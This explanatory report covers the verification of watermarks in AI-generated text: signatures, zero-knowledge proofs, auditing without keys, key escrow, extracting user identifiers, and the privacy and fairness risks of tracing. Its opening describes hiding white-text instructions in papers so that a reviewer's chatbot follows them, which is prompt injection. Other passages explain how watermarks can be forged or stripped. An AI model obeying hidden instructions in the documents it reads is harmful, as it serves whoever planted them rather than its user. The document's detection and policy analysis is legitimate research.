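In their main proposal, a conference that forbids reviewers to use chatbots hides an instruction in each paper it sends out, for example in white text on a white page. The instruction is to prefer words that begin with certain letters, so the method does not involve the provider's sampling software. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot, the review will contain unusually many such words, and the organisers can detect the excess with the same z-test used for green lists.

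Liu and colleagues want the organisers rather than the papers' authors to insert these instructions, because an author could falsely accuse a reviewer who wrote a negative review. A provider has the same conflict of interest when somebody asks about its own model. The method catches only people who give the chatbot the whole document. It also depends on the chatbot following hidden instructions, which providers try to prevent because attackers use such instructions too.

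*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that the incentives also improve when nobody tries to identify individuals. For example, a social network might only want to know what share of its posts is AI-generated. If it punishes no one, its users have little reason to remove the watermarks, and the network gets a better estimate. The estimate could help with research and policy, but it doesn't help a teacher decide whether a particular essay was AI-generated.

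### Who should be allowed to use a detector

Restricting access protects people other than the provider, because a forged mark can damage the reputation of anyone who appears to have passed off a model's text as their own. A provider that gives its detector only to schools, platforms or investigators can set conditions, watch for people probing it, and explain to users what a positive result means. Milis and colleagues also propose licensing the full detector to such trusted partners and giving the public a weaker one.

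Liu and colleagues note that somebody has to build and pay for the central infrastructure of such a system and decide who qualifies, which raises questions of fairness, transparency and competition law. A freelance journalist or a small school may not qualify. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, adds that a detector may disappear if its developer goes out of business, and that a person who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to try every provider's detector. If even one provider refuses access, negative results from the others mean less.

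*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey, makes the more general objection that accountability suffers when only one party can verify a watermark, because viewers, auditors and regulators all have to accept that party's word.

Milis and colleagues see more everyday uses for an open detector. Most people who receive generated text have not received a forgery, and much of the text that AI agents send for their users reaches readers unaltered. Someone with no relationship to the provider could check whether an agent wrote an email they received. It matters less in such cases that a determined person can remove the mark.

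On the evidence so far, a public yes-or-no detector with query limits seems worth its risks. The harder disagreement is over whether public detectors should report scores. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release detectors that do, because outsiders could then measure how well the watermark survives editing and how often the detector flags human text that a model has edited. Providers' detectors already compute such a score internally, but Milis and colleagues found that revealing scores makes forgery practical.

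One way to reconcile the two is to give the public a verdict and only accredited examiners the scores, an option that Nemecek and colleagues also mention. An examiner with scores could study the detector much more closely than the public can, but the scores would still come from the provider unless the examiner also had the key.

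## Verification that does not need the provider's secret key

*DHMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark with a public key, distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection means that anyone can run the test. Public verifiability also requires that only the provider can produce text that passes. Publishing the key to an ordinary watermark achieves only public detection, because anyone with the key can also forge the watermark.

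### Hiding a digital signature in the text

Digital signatures are publicly verifiable, but plain text has nowhere to attach one. In October 2023, Fairoze and colleagues proposed writing the signature into the text itself. The provider publishes a public key and a random string that fixes the hash functions. In the most compact version they tested, the software produces a reply as follows:

1. The model writes an opening of 16 characters in the usual way.
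2. The software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the private key.
3. It adds redundant bits, so that a detector can correct a few errors. This gives 360 bits in total.
4. It scrambles these bits using a second hash of the opening, which makes them look random.
5. It writes the bits into the rest of the text, two at a time. The model generates the next 16 characters, and the software hashes them together with the earlier blocks. If the hash gives the two bits it needs, it keeps the block. Otherwise, it discards the block and the model tries again.

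Researchers call the last step rejection sampling. Suppose the next two bits are 10 and the text so far ends with "The weather today is cold and". The model continues with "grey, with a lig", but the hash of this block gives 01 instead of 10, so the software discards the block and tries again. Two bits have four possible values, so about one attempt in four succeeds, and the model writes about four times as much text as the user receives.

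To check a text, anyone can treat 16 characters as a possible opening and hash the blocks that follow to read the bits. They then unscramble the bits, correct any errors and verify the signature with the public key. If the check fails, they try again from the next position. In tests by Fairoze and colleagues, a check took about a hundredth of a second, but the software did not have to search for the start of the signature.

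Predictable text can stall this process. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" gives the wrong bits, the model could keep producing it forever. So after a set number of attempts, the software accepts the block whose bits are closest to the required ones, and the detector has to correct the remaining error.

### What the signature proves

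Fairoze and colleagues prove four properties:

- **Completeness.** The detector recognises any marked text that is long enough and has not been edited.
- **Soundness.** Nobody without the private key can make a text that passes, unless it repeats a stretch of the provider's genuine output at least as long as the opening.
- **Robustness.** The detector still recognises an edited text if a long enough stretch survives unchanged.
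- **Distortion-freeness.** Nobody without the public key can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output.

The proofs assume that each block could have turned out in many different ways. If no block has a probability above 2^(−α), then for nearly every choice of hash function, the chance that a block hashes to 1 differs from one half by less than

½ × √α × 2^(−α/2)

With α = 20, no block has a probability above about one in a million, and the difference is below 0.0022. With α = 4, the upper limit on the difference is 0.25, which guarantees very little. Sixteen characters are only about three words, so a model with predictable output may often fail to meet the assumption.

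The exception in the soundness property matters because the signature covers only the opening and the hash functions are public. Someone could keep a genuine opening and use another model to write new text that hashes to the same signature bits. A valid signature therefore proves that the provider signed those 16 characters, but not that its model wrote the rest. Signing a longer opening would cover more of the text, but never the part that carries the signature. *DHMark* similarly claims only that its test shows a text contains provider-authorised evidence.

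A signature protects outsiders better than an ordinary watermark in one respect. If the provider has published its public key in advance, it can't falsely claim that its model wrote an old dissertation, because the dissertation would contain a valid signature only by chance.

Outsiders still have to trust that the public key belongs to the provider. A certificate can establish this, as in C2PA. They must also trust the provider to guard its private key and to sign all its output. A provider that wants to disown some of its text can leave out the signature, and no test of the text will reveal the omission.

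### Length, quality and editing

One signature took up about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) in the compact version and about 2,000 tokens with blocks of 32 characters. Many chatbot replies are much shorter. Unlike an ordinary watermark, a signature provides no evidence until it is complete.

Editing causes a similar problem, because changing one letter can destroy a signature, while an ordinary watermark usually survives light editing. If an editor changes a letter halfway through the 360 bits, the remaining 180 bits become random, because each block's hash depends on the blocks before it. About 90 of those bits will be wrong, and the error-correcting code used in these tests could correct only two. Adding or deleting a letter also shifts the boundaries of all the later blocks.

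The provider can write several signatures into a long text, and a single intact one is enough for verification. But the robustness property requires the text to contain an unchanged stretch about twice as long as one signature, or around 2,000 tokens in the compact version. Luan and colleagues found that the scheme failed when they replaced words with synonyms and when another model paraphrased the text.

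The evidence on text quality conflicts. Fairoze and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate 250 passages from each version of their scheme and from the unmarked Mistral 7B model. The average scores were all between 27 and 40 out of 100 and did not differ significantly. Luan and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured a perplexity of 1,885 for marked text, compared with 5.1 for unmarked text. In an instruction-following version of the model, the signature reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81 percent to 1 percent.

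The difference probably depends on the task, because a mathematics answer leaves the model much less choice of words than a news story does. Fairoze and colleagues also prevented the model from stopping until the signature was complete, which suits a long article better than a short answer. Generation was also slow, and Luan and colleagues measured 181 milliseconds per token, compared with 25 without a watermark.

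Later designs address some of these problems. UPV trains one neural network to insert a watermark and another, which the provider publishes, to detect it. It works on much shorter texts, and Luan and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems only to 79 percent. But UPV has no cryptographic proof that forgery is hard, and its published detector wrongly flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts. Fairoze and colleagues point to a 2024 scheme by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra whose watermark anyone can check and which tolerates a limited number of edits, although it still needs to become more efficient in practice.

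### Proving the detector's answer

A provider can also keep an ordinary watermark with a secret key and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the detector honestly. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) applies this method to green lists, SynthID-Text and a multi-bit scheme called Segment-Watermark.

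Before using a key, the provider publishes a hash of it. The hash is called a commitment because the provider can't later substitute another key that matches it. If a 200-token text is disputed, the provider runs the detector and announces the number of green tokens, say 125. It then proves that it knows a key that matches the published hash and that exactly 125 tokens in the text are green under that key. Anyone can check the proof and calculate the z-score of 3.54.

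To build the proof, the provider turns the detector's calculation into equations. Some describe the hash for each token, others compare the result with the threshold that decides whether the token is green, and the rest count the green tokens. The proof shows that the provider has a key that satisfies all the equations. Because the equations are the same for every token, a technique called folding can merge many checks into one.

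The provider has to change its watermark to make the proof practical. The usual green-list method shuffles the whole vocabulary at every step, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Duan and colleagues instead give each token its own hash value and call the token green if the value is below a fixed threshold. They also replace standard hash functions with ones made mostly of additions and multiplications. They report that the modified watermarks work about as well as the originals. However, a provider can't use this method to prove claims about text it has already marked in the old way.

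The table shows how long they took to prepare and generate a proof on a server, using the fastest version for each length.

| Watermark | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 | about 16 seconds |
| Green list | 2,000 | about 30 seconds |
| SynthID-Text | 200 | about 32 seconds |
| SynthID-Text | 2,000 | about 175 seconds |
| Segment-Watermark, 24 bits | 1,920 | about 75 seconds |

Checking a proof took less than two seconds. For a 200-token text with a green-list mark, the proofs were 0.8 to 14 kilobytes. The time and data required are trivial for a court case but too great for a website that wants to check every post.

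Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) describes a much faster system, zkWM. The company reports that generating and checking a proof together take 305 to 455 milliseconds on a desktop processor for texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The announcement doesn't give the proof size. Part of the speed may come from a simpler watermark, since Nethermind describes proving that tokens belong to secret green and red lists and doesn't mention a separate hash calculation for each token. The system can also prove that a text is unmarked.

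### Why the provider must commit to its key early

A proof that the provider ran the detector correctly is useless if the provider could choose the key after seeing the text. A provider that wanted to disown the text with 125 green tokens could pick a new key at random. About 100 tokens would be green under that key, and the provider could truthfully prove it. A provider that wanted to claim someone else's text could search for a key under which many of its tokens were green. The commitment prevents both if it is reliably dated before the text appeared.

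A provider could still commit to thousands of keys and use whichever gives the answer it wants, so the published record should state which key applies to which model and period. Luan and colleagues similarly note that the person running the test could try several valid records and report only the one that gives a positive result.

The provider could also commit to one key and mark its text with another. Outsiders can check for this by collecting fresh replies from the model and asking the provider to prove that they contain the committed key's watermark. If they don't, the provider isn't using that key. Sampling can't show which key the provider used for a particular letter, but it makes routine cheating risky.

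The mathematics doesn't force the provider to produce a proof. The provider can refuse, say that it has lost the key, or not answer. A court can order it to comply or treat a refusal as evidence against it, but a teacher can't. Even so, refusing is more conspicuous than lying, and a provider that routinely supplies proofs would have to explain why it won't supply a particular one.

PVMark's proofs also reveal the number of green tokens. If anyone could request a proof, a forger could compare the counts for two versions of a text, which is the kind of feedback Milis and colleagues found dangerous. A provider could limit requests or, as in Nethermind's system, prove only that the count exceeds the threshold.

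### Checking a text without showing it to the provider

The provider has to see a text to produce a zero-knowledge proof about it. This is a problem if the text is a medical record or confidential code. In April 2026, Luan and colleagues introduced VOW, a protocol that lets a person check a text for the watermark without showing the text to the provider or learning the provider's key.

The scheme was designed partly for a different kind of dispute, in which a company pays for access to an expensive model but suspects that the seller is answering with a cheaper one. The company can test the replies for the expensive model's watermark. Editing would damage the watermark, but that matters little here because the company has the replies exactly as they arrived. Privacy matters more, because the company may otherwise have to send its confidential text to a business that had no part in writing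 it.

VOW uses a green-list watermark in which a token's colour depends on the secret key, the token itself and the two tokens before it. The customer needs the provider's key to find the colour but doesn't want to reveal the tokens. A small example shows how the customer can find the colour without revealing them. All the calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The customer hashes the three tokens and gets 3. It picks a secret number, 5, and sends the provider 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 13.
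2. The provider's key is 4. It calculates 13⁴, which leaves 18, and sends this back.
3. The customer raises 18 to the power 9, which undoes its own secret number, and gets 12.

If the provider had seen the original number, it would also have got 12 from 3⁴. But it saw only 13, which could have come from any other tokens combined with a different secret number. The customer hashes the 12 together with the tokens to get a value between 0 and 1, and the token is green if that value is below 0.5. The real protocol uses numbers so large that nobody can find the key by trial and error.

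The provider must also prove that it used the right key. In the example, it would have published 2⁴, or 16, as its public key. It then proves that the same power turns 2 into 16 and 13 into 18, without revealing the power. One proof can cover all the tokens in a text. The customer counts the green tokens and runs the statistical test itself, so the provider can't get a false result accepted, though it can refuse to answer.

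The customer can later show the text and the record of the exchange to a judge, who can repeat the check without contacting the provider. The provider learns only the length of the text from the calculation, although it may see which account sent the request and when.

VOW detected 94 percent of marked texts of 100 tokens and 99 percent of those of 200 tokens at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. The calculations for a 500-token text took about 62 milliseconds, plus the time to send about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself. Watermarking raised perplexity from 5.1 to 6.7. After another model paraphrased the texts, VOW detected fewer than 10 percent of them, even at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

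VOW is less convincing as a test for a substituted model, because it assumes that the provider inserts watermarks honestly and may cheat only when somebody checks them. A company that runs both an expensive model and a cheap one could mark the cheap model's replies with the expensive model's key, and they would pass. The test is more useful against a reseller that doesn't have the key. A customer could ask the laboratory that makes the expensive model to help check the reseller's replies, without showing the laboratory the replies.

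A revised version of the paper narrows the aim to letting an organisation check whether texts it already holds carry a particular system's watermark. Luan and colleagues say that a positive result supports a link between a text and that system only if nobody uses the key outside the system and nobody used the detector's answers to write the text. VOW makes such misuse harder to spot because the provider can't see what people are testing.

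### Testing without a key at all

All these designs require the provider to adopt a new or modified watermark. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* presents TTP-Detect, which an independent auditor could use with an existing watermark. The provider lets the auditor use its model with the watermark on or off, but keeps the key and the method secret. The auditor then checks whether a disputed text looks more like the model's watermarked or unwatermarked output.

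The auditor first trains a smaller model, called a proxy, to distinguish watermarked text from unwatermarked text. In the experiments, the researchers took the first 30 tokens of each of 6,000 web passages, had the provider's model continue them with and without the watermark, and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the continuations.

To test a disputed text, the auditor sends its first 50 tokens to the provider's model as a prompt and collects 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. The proxy converts every text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. TTP-Detect then calculates four scores:

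- It finds the seven reference texts nearest to the disputed one and measures how strongly the marked ones dominate.
- It measures whether the disputed text is closer to the centre of the marked group or the unmarked group, allowing for the shape of each group.
- It compares the average distances to the texts in each group, which also works when the groups have irregular shapes.
- It uses another small model to measure how predictable the words are and how much this varies, then ranks the text against both groups.

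A formula fitted to earlier examples combines the four scores into one. The researchers tested seven watermarks on two models. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on news-like web text from the C4 collection, which supplied the training passages, and on OpenGen, which was not used to train the proxy. The thresholds balance missed watermarks against false alarms.

| Watermark | C4: marked texts detected | C4: false alarms | OpenGen: marked texts detected | OpenGen: false alarms |
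|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, the standard green list | 98.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Unigram | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |
| SWEET | 98.5% | 3.5% | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| MorphMark | 94.5% | 3.5% | 92.5% | 16.5% |
| SymMark | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 86.5% | 7.0% | 87.5% | 21.5% |
| Unbiased | 87.0% | 15.5% | 79.5% | 22.5% |

The results were worst for SynthID-Text and Unbiased, which preserve the model's average probabilities and so leave fewer detectable side effects. This limitation is serious because Gemini and Claude both use versions of SynthID-Text. At a false alarm rate of 21.5 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about one in five unmarked texts.

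The false alarm rates were also measured on unmarked text from the same model. A student's own essay may differ from both groups of reference texts, so an auditor would need to measure the error rate on human writing before using the test in a school.

Across six kinds of editing, including paraphrase by GPT-5.1, TTP-Detect ranked a marked KGW text above an unmarked one 98 percent of the time on average. This suggests that it withstands editing well, but the researchers edited only the marked texts, so the detector may have responded to signs of editing as well as what remained of the watermark.

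Some of the evidence from a test without the secret key isn't specific to that key. For SynthID-Text, the score based on predictable words was the most useful in most of the tests. Another company's model with a similar watermark might shift this score in the same way, so a high score is weaker evidence of which company's model wrote the text than a positive result from a test with the right key.

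### Who supplies the reference texts

The test requires the provider's cooperation, because the provider supplies all the reference texts, both for training the proxy and for each test. An auditor can't obtain them as an ordinary customer, since customers normally can't turn the watermark on or off.

A dishonest provider could also sabotage the proxy's training by marking the auditor's samples with a different key from the one it uses for customers, or by leaving the supposedly marked samples unmarked. The proxy would then learn the wrong pattern and probably miss the real watermark. The provider also sees the first 50 tokens of every disputed text, which may be enough for it to recognise a well-known case.

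The auditor could reduce these risks by collecting marked replies through ordinary customer accounts and checking that they resemble the official samples. Unmarked samples are harder to get independently unless the model's weights are public. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to trust the provider to say whether a text is marked, but still has to trust the samples used to decide.

Each test takes little time to run. Generating the reference texts took about six seconds, and the auditor's own calculations took less than two. But the researchers trained a separate proxy for each combination of model and watermark, so an auditor would probably need new samples whenever a provider changed either.

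### Giving the key to an appointed body

The simplest alternative is for the provider to give its key to a body appointed by a court, a regulator or the industry. That body can run the ordinary text-only detector on any text, including text the provider marked years ago, without telling the provider. It gets the same accuracy from that detector as the provider would, and it needs no cryptography beyond what it takes to store the key securely.

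Duan and colleagues object that a key handed to a court may leak, and the provider could not replace the key in text it had already published. The risk of a leak grows with the number of bodies that hold the key. Any body that holds the key could also forge the watermark, and outsiders would have to trust the results it reports.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models*, propose giving each chosen detector its own secret key instead of a copy of the provider's. The provider writes a signature into the text, much as Fairoze and colleagues do, and only the chosen detectors can check it. If one detector accepts a text, the others should too. Someone who steals one detector's key can't use it to forge text that the other detectors would accept.

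Huang and colleagues designed the scheme so that the detectors can't prove their findings to anyone else. Working together, the detectors could create a text that looks exactly like a marked one to an outsider, even if the outsider has all their keys. This lets users deny having used the model if a detector leaks its key. The scheme suits a group of schools that want to check essays privately, but it doesn't help a school that has to justify its finding to a court, unless the court is also one of the detectors. In an optional version, the provider can choose to publish a proof that a text came from its model.

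For watermarks already in use, sharing the key with an appointed body is the most practical of these options. The signature and proof designs require providers to change their watermarks, and TTP-Detect makes too many mistakes on SynthID-Text to support an accusation. Providers could easily improve the key-sharing arrangement by publishing a dated hash of each key when they start using it. The appointed body could then check the key it received against the hash, and a court could have a second expert repeat the test in private.

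| Design | Who runs the test | Can the provider block it? | What others must trust | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the text | Anyone | No, if it signed the text | The provider signs its output and protects its private key | Needs about 1,000 tokens with almost no editing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider, with a proof that anyone can check | Yes | The committed key is the one in use | Requires a modified watermark, and the provider sees the text |
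| VOW | The person with the text, with the provider's help | Yes | The committed key is the one in use | Requires a modified watermark and mostly unedited text |
| TTP-Detect | An auditor, with samples from the provider | Yes | The provider's samples are genuine and the auditor is honest | 7 to 22 percent false alarms on SynthID-Text |
| Key shared with an appointed body | The appointed body | Not once the body has the right key | The body is honest and keeps the key secure | A leaked key allows forgery |

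## What an extracted identifier does and does not establish

Suppose an independent examiner has the right key and extracts the user number 4,211,907 from the newspaper's threatening letter. To hold a person responsible for the letter, an accuser would have to establish every claim in this table.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text matches the key | The text, the key and a test with a known false positive rate | Whoever has the key | Unmarked text can match by chance |
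| The provider's model produced the text | Signs that nobody misused the key, or a stored copy of the output | The provider | Somebody forged the mark or altered genuine output |
| The number is 4,211,907 | The extraction, and how often such extractions are wrong | Whoever has the key | Short, predictable or edited text causes errors |
| The number belongs to a particular account | The table of numbers and accounts, with dates | The provider or an escrow agent | The entry is wrong, missing or shared by several users |
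| The account holder made the request | Login, device and payment records | The provider, an employer or a reseller | Somebody else used the account |
| That person sent the letter or is answerable for it | Email records, witnesses, the envelope | Police, websites, witnesses | Somebody else copied the text and sent it |

The watermark provides evidence about the key, the model and the number, but not about who was typing or who sent the letter. A p-value of one in a billion for the match with the key doesn't make it more likely that the account holder was typing. If each of the six claims independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 74 percent.

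Anthropic states that Claude's watermark has no bearing on authorship or legal responsibility. Adding a user number to the watermark would not change this. If a novelist asked a model for a threatening letter to use in a story, and someone who read the draft mailed the letter to a newspaper, the number would identify the novelist's account.

### Getting the whole number right

An accusation depends on every bit of the identifier being correct, because an identifier with one wrong bit may belong to someone else. QuantileMark got 95 percent of bits right on question answering and 98.9 percent on news-like text. If errors were independent, it would recover all 24 bits 29 percent of the time on question answering (0.95²⁴) and 77 percent of the time on news-like text.

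Bit errors tend to cluster in particular texts. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an older scheme called BiMark on 32-bit messages in 200-token texts. BiMark got 93.2 percent of the bits right. If the errors had been independent, 11 percent of the messages would have been fully correct, but 21 percent were. Some texts probably leave the model so little choice of words that many bits go wrong, while others produce no errors.

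A scheme's design can also cause errors to cluster within a message. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that must recover one setting before it can read the rest of the message. With the weakest watermark tested, the detector got this setting wrong for one message in 100 and read 37.5 percent of that message's bits correctly, which is no better than guessing.

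The harm from a misread number depends on what share of the possible numbers are in use. If the provider has assigned all 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, every misreading gives another customer's number. If it has a million customers and picks their numbers at random from the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers, only about one number in 4,300 belongs to anyone. Most misreadings would then give an unused number, and the examiner could tell it was wrong.

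*Look It Up* (2026) systematically uses such gaps. Its detector compares the extracted bits with a list of valid identifiers and picks the nearest one. The more bits differ between the two, the less the examiner should trust the result. Searching a list of four billion entries would be impractical, so a variant for long numbers uses an error-correcting code and counts the corrected bits instead.

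### Correcting errors

The simplest error-correcting code writes every bit three times and takes the majority. Park and colleagues use more efficient codes that double the length of the message. Their detector also uses the margin of each vote. A bit that wins by 100 votes to 99 is little better than a guess, while one that wins by 100 to 0 is nearly certain, so the detector looks for the valid message that best fits the clear votes.

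The error-correcting code lowered the share of bits read correctly before correction from 96.7 to 90.5 percent, because the same 200 tokens had to carry twice as many bits. But it raised the share of 32-bit messages recovered in full from 56 to 90 percent, which made the scheme much better at identifying users.

The code also helped messages survive editing. After synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, the detector recovered 86 percent of 16-bit messages, compared with 31 percent for BiMark. In the tests of the binomial scheme, similar editing left almost no messages intact, but those messages were twice as long and the text was probably less varied.

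*CORE-BREW* (2026) warns that error correction can turn unmarked text into a valid identifier if the detector accepts any corrected message. The provider can reduce this risk by adding check bits computed from the rest of the message. According to *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, a random message matches its k check bits with a probability of about 2^(−k). Twenty check bits would let through about one random message in a million, but a 24-bit user number would then take up 44 bits of the text's limited capacity.

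### Declining to answer

A detector can also return no identifier when the evidence is weak. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) describes such a detector for a multi-bit version of the Gumbel scheme. The detector splits the message into parts, tries every possible value of each part and adds up the usual Gumbel scores for each value. The correct value tends to score higher, while the scores of wrong values follow a known distribution.

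Suppose 100 tokens carry an 8-bit part of the message, and the best of its 256 possible values scores 150. A wrong value scores 100 on average and reaches 150 about six times in a million, so the chance that any of the 255 wrong values reaches 150 is at most 0.15 percent. An examiner could therefore accept the best value if the allowed risk of error is 1 percent, but not if it is 0.1 percent.

The table shows how often the detector gave no answer for a part of the message when the texts were 150 tokens long and the permitted risk was 1 percent.

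| Kind of text | Qwen 3.5, text only | Qwen 3.5, with the model | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 8% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Stories | 2% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| News summaries | 73% | 39% | 99% | 66% |

It returned a wrong value for fewer than 1 percent of the marked parts in every case. Because of this caution, an examiner who has only the text would rarely recover a user number from a short news summary.

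The evidence is weaker for stricter limits. With the limit at 1 in 1,000, the text-only detector should have found a message in about one of 950 unmarked parts from Qwen, but it found messages in six. Relying on a claimed error rate of one in a million would require a far larger test. The limit also covers only reading errors, and Batorski and colleagues warn that a stolen key or a forged number could still lead to a false accusation.

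### One text against a million users

Suppose a provider with a million customers gives each one a separate key and tries all the keys on a disputed text, and each test has a false positive rate of one in a million. An unmarked text would then match at least one customer with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for any number of users. The formula also applies to a detector that tries every possible message and keeps the highest-scoring one. If police already suspect one customer and test only that customer's key, the chance of a false match remains one in a million. A court therefore needs to know how many users' keys the provider tested.

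The provider can make each test stricter. To keep the overall risk at one in a million, it needs a threshold of about one in a trillion for each customer. In the earlier green-list example, where 62.5 percent of the tokens were green, a marked text would need about 790 tokens to reach that threshold, compared with 360 when testing a single suspect.

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 texts each, then added users who had written nothing. They held the overall rate of false positives, where the detector flags unmarked text, at one in a million. As the number of users rose from 10 to 10,000, the share of green-list texts traced to the right user fell from 69 to 55 percent. They found no false accusations at this threshold, where the detector flags marked text but names the wrong user, so the drop came mostly from texts the detector missed.

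*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) examines a provider that uses the same evidence to decide whether a text is marked and which user's number it carries. As the number of possible users rose from 20 to 2,000, the false positive rate rose from 17.8 to 29.5 percent. The paper's formula has the same form as the one above, so the rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of users and then levels off, although the paper describes the growth as exponential.

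Their remedy is to put two watermarks in the text. A hash of the preceding tokens determines whether each token carries a general mark, which is the same for everyone, or the user's own mark. The detector tests for the general mark first and looks for a user only if it finds that mark. The number of users no longer affects the test for the general mark.

With 1,000 possible users, this reduced the false positive rate from 23.1 to 10.9 percent, and to 9.2 percent when the detector required strong evidence of both marks. The share of texts handled entirely correctly, including the user's number, fell from 75.4 to about 72 percent because only half of the tokens carried that number. Fu and Russell tuned their thresholds on sample texts and did not fix a strict error rate, so even the improved false positive rates are far too high to support an accusation. The general mark also can't prevent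 the detector from naming the wrong user for a marked text.

### What outsiders learn without a name

Once outsiders can extract identifiers, they can infer that two texts with the same number probably came from the same account, so the claim by Zhu and colleagues that identifiers are meaningless to third parties no longer holds.

Such a match is strong evidence when there are few texts. Suppose 800 million users share 16.8 million numbers, and a website checks forty reviews from unrelated accounts. The chance that any two carry the same number is about 1 in 21,500. But if the website compares 10,000 texts from different accounts, it should expect about three matching pairs by chance.

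The outsider can often link two texts from the same account without reading their numbers correctly. If a detector gets 95 percent of bits right and errors are independent, the numbers it reads from two such texts will match in at least 21 of 24 bits about 81 percent of the time. Two texts with unrelated numbers will match that closely only about once in 7,200 comparisons.

People who publish often are also easier to identify. A detector with 95 percent bit accuracy recovers the whole number from one post only 29 percent of the time, but taking a majority vote on each bit across five posts from the same blog raises that to about 97 percent. A signed letter or a leaked customer list could then link all of those posts to a name.

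The provider can learn even more, because it has the user records. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) warns that providers could see where users post the models' output, perhaps without the users being able to tell. Fu and Russell give the example of someone who asks a model to reword a text to disguise their writing style. The user number in the new version would then link it to the person who was trying to stay anonymous.

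Yoo and colleagues reply that the provider learns nothing this way unless the user publishes the text, and that people often publish on sites where others can already identify them. This is reasonable for posts under a person's own name, but it doesn't help a whistleblower or a patient who writes on a health forum under a pseudonym. Fu and Russell offer a better defence by arguing that user numbers could replace more intrusive monitoring. A provider could check published text to find and close accounts that produce spam, without inspecting every customer's requests.

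Giving every response a fresh number would stop outsiders from linking texts, but the provider could still trace them. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give up tracing. They point to accusations of surveillance after Anthropic announced its watermark, and argue that users who feel watched will reword their text to remove the evidence. Their watermark makes it possible to measure how much model-written text a collection contains while limiting what any one text reveals.

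Their software uses the key to classify each complete reply as red or green, and returns green replies immediately. At one of the stricter privacy settings tested, it returns a red reply 37 percent of the time and otherwise generates another, so each returned reply takes about 1.5 attempts on average. If half of all possible replies are green, about 73 percent of marked replies will be green, compared with 50 percent of other texts. A single green text is therefore very weak evidence against its author.

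The evidence is useful only when combined across many texts. If 55 percent of a website's 10,000 posts are green, the estimated share written by the model is (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50), or about 22 percent. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text, such estimates were typically off by about 4 percentage points at this setting. With only 100 essays and a weaker privacy setting, they were off by about 11 points. A website could use such a watermark to estimate how many of its posts the model wrote, but nobody could use it to trace a single text, such as a threatening letter, to its author.

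### Four hard cases

Suppose the provider closes account 4,211,907 over a harassing post, and the account holder says she never generated it. The detector may have misread the number, the table may contain an error, or somebody else may have used her account. She can search her chat history, but not finding the post there proves little because she could have deleted the conversation.

The best evidence is probably the provider's log of requests. If the log contains a request from her account that produced the post, it supports the watermark result and shows what she asked for. If a complete log contains no such request, the accusation should fail. But the provider made the accusation and holds the log, the key and the table, so an outside examiner would have to check that nobody changed them after the dispute began.

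**Somebody may have forged the mark.** A forger without the key could try to learn the pattern from replies to their own accounts. In a scheme such as MPAC, the vocabulary lists are the same for every user, and a user's number only determines which list the software favours. A forger who learned the lists could therefore probably write another user's number.

An easier method is to change a few words in a genuine text from the victim's blog, because the changed words are usually too few to test separately. The request log would help here too, by showing what the model originally wrote. Without a log, the victim needs an earlier copy of the text, and an examiner needs to know who had access to the key.

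**Several people may use the same account.** A family may share a subscription, a company may have one account for 500 employees, and a reseller may send requests from thousands of customers through a single account. In each case, a correctly extracted number identifies only the account, and the accuser needs other records to find the person.

A number for each request would help more than a number for each account, since it would give the exact time of the request. An employer or reseller could then search its own logs for whoever was using the service at that time. The search still wouldn't expose a thief who had used an employee's password. The provider's terms may hold the account holder responsible for what others do with the account, but that doesn't mean the account holder wrote the letter.

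If the provider has shut down or deleted its account records but the key survives, an examiner can still extract the number but can't look it up. The examiner can then identify the user only by finding another text with the same number and a known author. A third party's list of company identifiers, as in the CredID scheme by Jiang and colleagues, could still show which company's model wrote the letter, but not which customer requested it.

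If the provider gave a deleted account's number to a new customer, an old letter would point to the wrong person. The provider should therefore either record in the table when each assignment began and ended or never reuse a number. Escrow would preserve the table if the provider went bankrupt, but the escrow agent would have to keep sensitive records for as long as people might dispute old texts.

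### What a fair process would require

US evidence law gives some idea of what a court would ask. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a party presents a machine's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A provider's employee who ran a watermark detector and printed the result could be in the same position.

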